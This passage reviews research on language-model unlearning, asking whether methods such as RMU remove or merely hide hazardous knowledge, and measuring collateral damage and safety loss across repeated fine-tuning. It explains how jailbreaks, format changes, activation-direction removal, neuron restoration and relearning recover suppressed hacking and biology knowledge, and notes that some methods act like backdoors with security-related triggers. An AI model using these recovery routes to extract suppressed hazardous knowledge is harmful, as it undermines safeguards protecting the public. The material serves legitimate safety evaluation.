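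In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Unlearning could carry over well to other languages, or the model could equally have never been able to answer such questions in those languages, because it learned about the authors in English. Asking the original model the same questions would distinguish between these explanations.

Earlier experiments had shown that an attack's success can depend heavily on the method the attacker chooses. Deeb and Roger recount that a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books revealed information when researchers changed the format of the questions. RMU, the activation-scrambling method, withstood many automated jailbreaks but not ones that people wrote by hand.

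### Probabilities and the inside of the model

A model can rank the right answer above the wrong ones even if it never outputs the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.1 each. Unlearning then shifts almost all the probability to nonsense, so the right answer falls to 0.0004 and each wrong one to 0.0001. The model now writes nonsense, but it still gives the right answer four times the probability of each wrong one.

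In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after unlearning in public models that other researchers had trained to forget hacking knowledge. They concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the detailed figures. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-cyber, the 1,987 WMDP questions about hacking. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the answers themselves. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still came first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before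 unlearning.

"Most" is a weaker standard than it sounds, because some of the earlier correct answers were guesses. Zephyr-7B scored 44% on hacking before unlearning. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 25% of the answers and guessed another 19% correctly. Those guesses may have rested on hints in the wording, which unlearning would not remove. Suppose unlearning removed all of the model's knowledge, but it got every one of those guesses right again and guessed at random on the questions it used to know. It would still rank the correct answer first on 57% of the questions it had once got right. That is the extreme case. If chance alone decided every guess, the figure would be 25%. Testing a model that was never trained on hacking would show where the real figure lies between the two.

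The experiments inside the models are more convincing. Hacking questions shifted the unlearned models' activations in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the researchers removed only that direction. These models then ranked the correct answer first 72% to 84% of the time, up from 32% to 47%. Removing a direction can't teach a model anything about hacking, so the knowledge must still have been there. The new figures are also well above the 57% that hints alone could explain in the example. The earlier figures were low enough that a researcher who looked only at probabilities might have counted these models as successes.

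According to 新智元, the methods suppressed answers in two main ways:

- Some methods install something like a backdoor, a hidden switch that changes a model's behaviour when a certain kind of input appears. Here the trigger is text about computer security, which disrupts the model's internal calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group. RMU's forget loss, with its meaningless target vector, asks for something very similar.
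- Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR block the answer near the output. The correct answer seems to form partway through the layers, and later layers push it back down. These methods raised the activity of some neurons that respond to all text by 3 to 50 times, or several hundred times with TAR.

In several of the models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. These neurons probably control whether the model uses the facts, rather than store them. Restoring neurons, unlike removing a direction, could in principle put facts back into the model. But a companion study of 18 facts found that erasing one usually took between 44 and 273 neurons, so a few dozen are unlikely to hold many separate facts.

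In the companion study, researchers also interfered with the neurons behind a model's knowledge of who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, and the model then named Borges instead of García Márquez. A fluent, plausible mistake like this is closer than gibberish or a refusal to what a model without the fact would produce.

Inspection tools can miss knowledge that a model still has. Deeb and Roger point out that linear probes do badly on RMU models even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge. A probe can only read an activation that the model computes, and RMU's scrambling ensures that the useful one never appears. Restoring neurons to an earlier state requires the original model, so an outside auditor who has only the unlearned model can't do it.

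### Relearning without reteaching

In an ordinary relearning test, quick recovery of the old score suggests that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. But if the training material contains the answers, as it may, the researcher can't tell whether the model remembered them or learned them again. The test also lacks a baseline, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a model that had lost the knowledge would need. Some methods slow down fine-tuning without removing anything, which would make the knowledge seem to be gone when it isn't.

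In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test that avoids this problem. They collected facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events, and made a model unlearn all of them. Then they split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, retrained the model on T, and tested it on V. As in Zheng and colleagues' later experiment with invented people, the retraining data contained no answers to the test questions, so any correct answers beyond lucky guesses had to come from the weights.

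A simple example shows why suppressed facts come back. Suppose a model's preference for the right answer to question i is g × m_i, where m_i is the knowledge it stores about that question and g is a setting shared by the whole subject. Suppression lowers g from 1 to −0.2 and leaves every m_i unchanged. Training on T pushes g back up, because that is the easiest way to correct all the answers in T, which also restores the answers to V. If unlearning had set every m_i to zero, training on T would restore only the values for T, and the model would still answer V at chance.

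The researchers mostly used Llama 3 8B, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. Besides the historical years, they used a version of WMDP without overlapping questions and a selection of MMLU in which T and V covered different subjects. They tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain loss, and training on wrong answers. The model unlearned plain statements, but the retraining and the test used multiple choice, because forgetting should not depend on the format. They summed up the outcome as

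recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on V / accuracy of the original model on V

with both models retrained on T first. For knowledge from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%, as long as the model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on the material it was meant to retain.

The recovery rate doesn't subtract guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the rate would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have kept 82% of the original's margin over guessing. Even if the knowledge were completely removed, guessing would give a rate of 36% instead of zero. After this correction, most of the knowledge was still there.

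Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retained material to 25%, which made the model useless in general, retraining still brought back most of the historical years.

Two controls support this result. In one, the researchers invented people with random birth years and ran the retraining on a model that had never seen any of them. Its accuracy on V never rose above 31.2%, not much more than guessing, so T doesn't give away the answers in V. In the other, they made sure that the knowledge was still in the model but hidden. They taught the model the birth years while changing only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and trained the second half to withhold some people's birth years and keep giving others'. Its accuracy on the withheld ones fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on T quickly raised it to 83%. The test therefore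 gives a low score when the knowledge is absent and recovers most of it when it is hidden, even if the model hides only some of the birth years.

The one encouraging result comes from a test with the same invented people. When the model had learned their birth years through fine-tuning instead of pretraining, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. Guessing accounts for most of a rate that low, so almost nothing was recovered. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to erase. They tried only one such dataset, but if they are right, benchmarks like TOFU make unlearning look more durable than it would be for hazardous knowledge, which models pick up in pretraining. The Microsoft study's high rates come from the easier setting, where facts are learned through fine-tuning.

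A model may also resist retraining only because the tester chose poor settings. RepNoise, a method designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning, at first looked like a possible exception. After a wider search over learning rates and training lengths, its model matched the fine-tuned original model on V. Seeing no recovery at one learning rate is therefore not enough to show that the knowledge is gone.

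The design suits separate facts better than skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of programming, which no one can split into two halves so that practicing one doesn't help with the other. Much of what makes a model dangerous in computer security is this kind of skill. For skills, evaluators can fall back on comparing how fast the model relearns the skill with how fast a model that never had it learns it.

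### What suppression is good for

Suppression still helps when users can reach a model only through a service the developer controls. These users can't retrain the model or edit its activations, and many will only ask direct questions. A model that doesn't mention a private address or a dangerous method in ordinary use is safer than one that does, and a developer can combine suppression with filters and monitoring. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may require only that information be hard enough to reach, but they argue that "hard enough" is difficult to measure because testers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks they haven't thought of.

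Suppression offers much less protection when a model's weights are public, because anyone who wants the knowledge can use every test in the table to try to recover it, and needs only one to work. Suppression is also not enough when a company has promised to delete someone's data. Deeb and Roger therefore recommend that researchers state whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach, and that they release the unlearned models so others can test them. Shone and Dunlap could examine 23 models only because other teams had released theirs.

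### Why no set of tests proves absence

Researchers can try only a finite number of prompts, edits and training runs, and a fact can remain in a model even if none of them reveals it. For example, a model could output a fact only when the prompt contains a particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ strings of that length, so testers who don't know the right one would almost certainly never find it.

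Retraining can also miss knowledge that a model still has. Suppose a model stores the answers to many independent yes-or-no questions, reverses each answer or not according to a separate coin toss, and keeps the results of the tosses elsewhere in its weights. Retraining on T could correct the answers in T, but it would not reveal which answers in V the model had reversed. Accuracy on V could stay at 50%, even though someone who knew where to look could read every answer from the weights. Deeb and Roger say their own test may fail in a similar way if a model hides each fact in a different place. Nothing suggests that current methods hide facts like this, but a developer who trained models specifically to pass the test might end up with one that does.

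More retraining can't settle whether knowledge is gone, because any model will learn a subject if it sees enough material on it. Every relearning test has to stop somewhere, and no stopping point proves that a determined attacker would find nothing left.

A fact counts as removed if the weights would have been the same had the fact been different, so how the developer produced the weights can also be evidence of removal. If no training text contains the fact or anything that implies it, the weights can't depend on it, and no test is necessary. Developers who filter their data aim for this guarantee, but it fails if the filter misses relevant text. If a model has already learned the fact, the developer would have to show that unlearning erased every trace of it, and none of the methods tested here comes with such a proof.

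## What else is lost along the way?

When developers fine-tune a model or make it forget a subject, they usually check the result they wanted and a few average scores. These checks catch a large or general decline, such as the drop in task accuracy that some models had under Safe LoRA. They are much worse at catching losses in a narrow subject that nobody thought to test.

### Why collateral loss escapes notice

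*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the retain set, the examples used to protect a model's other knowledge during unlearning, typically has nothing to do with the unlearning target. Tests of what the model kept usually rely on similarly general examples, so neither the training nor the testing covers subjects closely related to the forget set.

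A damaged model can appear to improve. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, using TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as the retain set. The model's TruthfulQA score rose from 56% to between 57.5% and 60.7%, probably because it had trained on the test, while its conversation score fell. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a neighbour set, close in meaning to the forget set, from a world set of general knowledge, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

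Random questions rarely find a narrow loss. Suppose a damaged topic accounts for 1 in 10,000 of the questions people might ask. The chance that an audit of 1,000 random questions includes none about that topic is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The audit therefore misses the damage about 90% of the time. It would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of including even one on the topic. Yet a service that answers a million questions a day would receive about 100 on the topic daily.

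One wrong answer wouldn't attract attention, because models get some ordinary questions wrong. Even a large drop in accuracy on a small topic barely affects the average. If a topic makes up 1% of a test and accuracy on it falls from 60% to 25%, the overall score drops by 0.35 percentage points.

Auditors can find damage more easily if they know where to look. If unlearning has damaged the model's answers to 10% of the questions close to the forget set, an auditor who asks 30 of those questions at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one damaged answer.

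### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko and colleagues looked for such losses. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer.

They searched in two ways. First, a language model took keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions around them. If a forget example explained how to mix two chemicals into a bomb, the model might write a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Second, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. A valid question earned 10 points if the answer was gibberish and fewer if the answer was better, while an invalid question earned nothing. Questions unlike the earlier ones earned a bonus. A filter then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered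 from the forget set.

The table gives the share of answers that a judge model scored 1 out of 10 after unlearning. Before unlearning, this share was never above 1%.

| Unlearning method | Questions built from keywords | Questions found by the trained searcher | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent plus mismatched answers (LLMU) | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.2% |
| Gradient ascent plus a penalty on KL divergence | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5% → 51.6% |
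| NPO plus a retain loss | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5% → 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5% → 57.4% |

The first three methods removed harmful answers about subjects such as drugs and weapons, and RMU removed dangerous biology from Zephyr-7B.

The 98.7% figure shows that the failures are repeatable, not that they are common, because the researchers kept only questions that had already made the model fail. For RMU, it comes from just 75 questions. The keyword questions are better evidence of how widespread the damage is, because the researchers wrote them without using the unlearned model's answers. RMU failed on 48 of the 105 keyword questions.

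The failures after RMU were mostly about virology, vaccines and related research. One model couldn't explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. The other three methods also damaged unrelated subjects, including cooking, folklore and everyday advice. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model just repeated the word "here".

Much of the damage near the forget set came at the end of training. After 600 steps of LLMU, only 4% of the model's answers on the forget set were still harmful, and its average score on the keyword questions was 7.0 out of 10. Continuing to step 740 removed the remaining harmful answers but lowered the score to 3.4. Stopping at step 600 wouldn't have prevented every loss, however, because the trained searcher still found many failures at that point.

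The damage also varied between training runs. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU three times with every weight trainable, the score on the keyword questions averaged about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2. The conversation score barely changed, so it was a poor indicator of these losses. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea of knowledge holes to models that also process images, where a hole can depend on the combination of a picture and a question.

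### Damage to nearby subjects

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured how the damage changes with distance from the forget set. They took 584 topics from the WMDP questions on dangerous biology and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to each. A language model then wrote 352,961 questions about those articles. For influenza B, the closest articles include other flu viruses, articles ranked 50 to 100 include the rhinovirus, and those beyond 500 have little to do with it. The ripple effect at distance x is

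average over topics at distance x of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

All eight unlearning methods tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance from it. Two methods, TAR and a version of gradient ascent with a retain loss, caused steep losses at every distance. Earlier researchers had tested the same methods on MMLU and reported minimal loss. For one method, the curve of accuracy against distance was nearly identical in four model families, so a developer may be able to predict the pattern of damage from the method alone.

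The unlearned models did much better on questions about the closest articles than on the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying subject. If so, unlearning can leave dangerous knowledge in place while damaging harmless knowledge of more distant subjects. Part of the gap may come from the generated questions, though, because C is the correct answer to 44% of them. A broken model that always chose C would score 44% without any knowledge of the subject.

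An unlearned model can also fail a harmless question because of the words around it. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. An RMU model answered "chlorophyll", but when a preface mentioned terms such as "biosecurity", it replied "This is a saaaa". The table shows the same effect on MMLU questions whose correct answers did not change. RMU-LAT adds adversarial training to RMU, and RA² is the researchers' own method.

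| How the question appears | RMU | RMU-LAT | RA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 56.4% | 57.5% | 56.6% |
| With words from the removed subject inserted | 51.5% | 46.5% | 55.7% |
| After a cue related to harmful biology | 50.0% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| After a WMDP question | 29.4% | 24.6% | 43.0% |

Scores of 25% to 29% are close to guessing, so distraction from the extra question probably doesn't fully explain them. The pattern fits the earlier finding that some unlearning methods work like a backdoor. The model retains its knowledge of chlorophyll but can't use it when the trigger is present. Questions from a doctor or biology teacher would be much more likely to set off the trigger than typical test questions.

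Some unlearning does little visible harm to related knowledge. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) reports that, after training to unlearn harmful answers, a Llama-3.1 model gave helpful answers to 97% of 100 harmless questions on related subjects, and a Mistral model to 99%. But a set of harmful answers may be easier to separate from related knowledge than a whole branch of biology, and 100 questions can easily miss a narrow loss. Li and colleagues, who created WMDP, didn't attempt unlearning for chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

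### Does a model need to know about harm?

Some knowledge closely related to a forget set is useful for safety. To warn someone not to mix two cleaning products, a model has to know that they produce a poisonous gas. The same fact could help someone make the gas deliberately, so removing it prevents both the misuse and the warning.

The best-known evidence that exposure to bad material can help concerns offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind WMDP) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text. They added posts from 4chan, a forum known for offensive content, to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained on more of these posts were better at recognising toxic text. They also wrote more toxic text at first, but developers could suppress it more easily. The table gives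 toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a test built around demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The researchers suggest that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions for different concepts overlap. In a tiny test model, a rare concept overlapped less with the others when the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity works the same way, a developer can suppress it with less effect on everything else.

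The advantage has limits. Strong steering damaged ordinary writing more in the model trained on forum posts, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the clean model. Weak steering made the forum-trained model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one, with a loss of only 2.65. When forum posts made up more than 10% of the training data, toxicity after steering began to rise again. Automated jailbreaks succeeded against strongly steered models 38.5% of the time after training on forum posts and 46% after clean training, but with 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

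Recognising an insult is also different from knowing how a pathogen spreads. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested the second kind of knowledge, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases from the pretraining data of 1.8-billion-parameter models, then trained the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The filtered model refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, without refusing ordinary instructions notably more often. When they removed whole documents instead, the model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

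Rathi and Radford think the first model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. That would explain why their result differs from the one on toxicity, since offensive posts mostly use words a model has seen elsewhere. But unfamiliarity is a crude signal. Their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A model without any virology might refuse every question about viruses because it couldn't tell a dangerous question from a student's homework question.

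Without refusal training, the filtered models often answered medical questions with confident falsehoods. For example, one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

All of this evidence comes from changes to pretraining data. Direct tests of whether models still recognise and refuse hazards after unlearning appear to be rare. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) shows that researchers can design methods related to RMU that also make a model refuse harmless instructions or stop refusing harmful ones. Because these effects were deliberate, they don't show how often ordinary unlearning weakens refusals by accident.

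A useful test would give the original and unlearned models the same requests about the removed subject. It would separately measure whether each model identifies the danger, refuses to help with it, and warns someone who is about to cause harm by mistake. Gibberish would fail all three measures, even though it would count as successful unlearning on a test of hazardous knowledge.

### Small losses add up

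Developers often update a model many times, and a loss too small to notice after one update can become serious after several. *SafeAnchor* trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five subjects, one after another. The table gives the model's combined safety score after each subject.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
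| 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 91.4 | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the model lost more than half of its safety score over the first three updates, while its MMLU score fell only from 46.1% to 44.8%. A developer who tracked only general knowledge would have missed the problem. SafeAnchor prevented most of the safety loss, but if the remaining decline continued at the same rate, the safety score would still fall by about 20 points over ten updates.

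Small losses can accumulate when each update is compared only with the previous version. If a developer accepts any update that keeps 95% of the previous version's score, ten updates could all pass and still reduce the score to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the original. SafeAnchor instead compares the refusal rate with the original model's, and starts a brief round of replay if it falls by more than 5%. When the first three updates were repeated five times, 3 of the 15 updates triggered replay, and one round was enough each time.

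SafeAnchor also recalculates its protected directions after every subject. The directions rotated gradually, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 between the first set and the set after three subjects. Without recalculation, the final safety score was 80.1 instead of 85.2. This is some of the most direct evidence that a fixed projection becomes outdated, although the full method also includes replay and a penalty on changed answers.

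Each protected direction is closed to new learning, so a long series of updates could in theory use up the available room. The layers the researchers examined were far from that limit, with only about eight of 131,072 directions needing protection. Even if each of five updates added eight more and the method never dropped any, the total would be only 48. In practice the number stayed near eight, because the method discards the least important directions when it merges old and new ones. This saves room but could also weaken the protection.

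Overlap between tasks and safety is a more immediate limit than the number of directions, since a new task may need the same directions that safety uses. After three subjects, the average task score was 58.3 with strict projection, compared with 62.7 with ordinary LoRA. Relaxing the projection in layers that mattered less for safety raised the task score to 60.8. It also raised the safety score from 79.6 to 82.4, so a stricter constraint isn't always safer. After five subjects, the task score was 58.9 with the full method and 57.8 with ordinary LoRA, so there was no sign yet that the model was running out of directions for new tasks.

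### Reducing the damage

One remedy in unlearning is to choose retain examples from the subjects most at risk. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that answers deteriorated more for retain examples whose activations were closer to those of the forget set, and proposed training on those examples more often. But the measured benefit of using neighbouring examples is sometimes small. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced them with general Wikipedia text, scores on neighbouring knowledge fell by only one to two points out of 100.

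The selection of neighbours has to be broad but still relevant. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), 10 or 20 close neighbours were too few to preserve useful answers, while 80 included less relevant examples and did worse than a moderate number. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that combining several kinds of neighbour worked better than using any single kind. Very close neighbours can also interfere with forgetting, as they did with RMU.

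RA² pulls activations for the forget set towards nearby activations from the retain set of ordinary text, rather than pushing them towards a meaningless vector as RMU does. Later layers then receive something they can process, which may explain why the model kept answering the chlorophyll question. After a WMDP question, the model still scores 43%, well below its usual 56.6%, so RA² reduces the damage but doesn't remove it.

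An adversarial search is good at finding losses, but repairing them is harder. Ko and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned model on the questions it had failed. Ordinary training raised its score on the keyword questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but 10% of its answers on the forget set became harmful again. Training the unlearned model to match the original model's output probabilities brought back 90% of the harmful answers. A new search still found failures in both fine-tuned models.

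One attempted fix was to add the failed questions to the retain set and repeat the unlearning from the original model. Over three rounds, the share of keyword questions with the lowest score went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. Among newly found questions, the share stayed between 87% and 95%. A developer can use a search for such failures to decide whether a model is fit for release, but shouldn't expect to fix them one by one.

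Staged release can catch some of what testing misses. A developer gives the changed model to a small group of users first and keeps the old weights in case it has to withdraw the changed model. If 1% of a million daily questions go to the changed model, a topic that accounts for 1 in 10,000 questions will come up about once a day. Someone still has to notice the bad answers. Running the old model on the same questions would help, because a large difference between their answers can reveal a loss that no user reports.

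None of these studies tested staged release, so the case for it rests on this reasoning. The developer also has to secure the old weights, and keeping them could break a promise to delete someone's data. If the developer publishes the new weights, withdrawing them later won't remove copies people have already downloaded.
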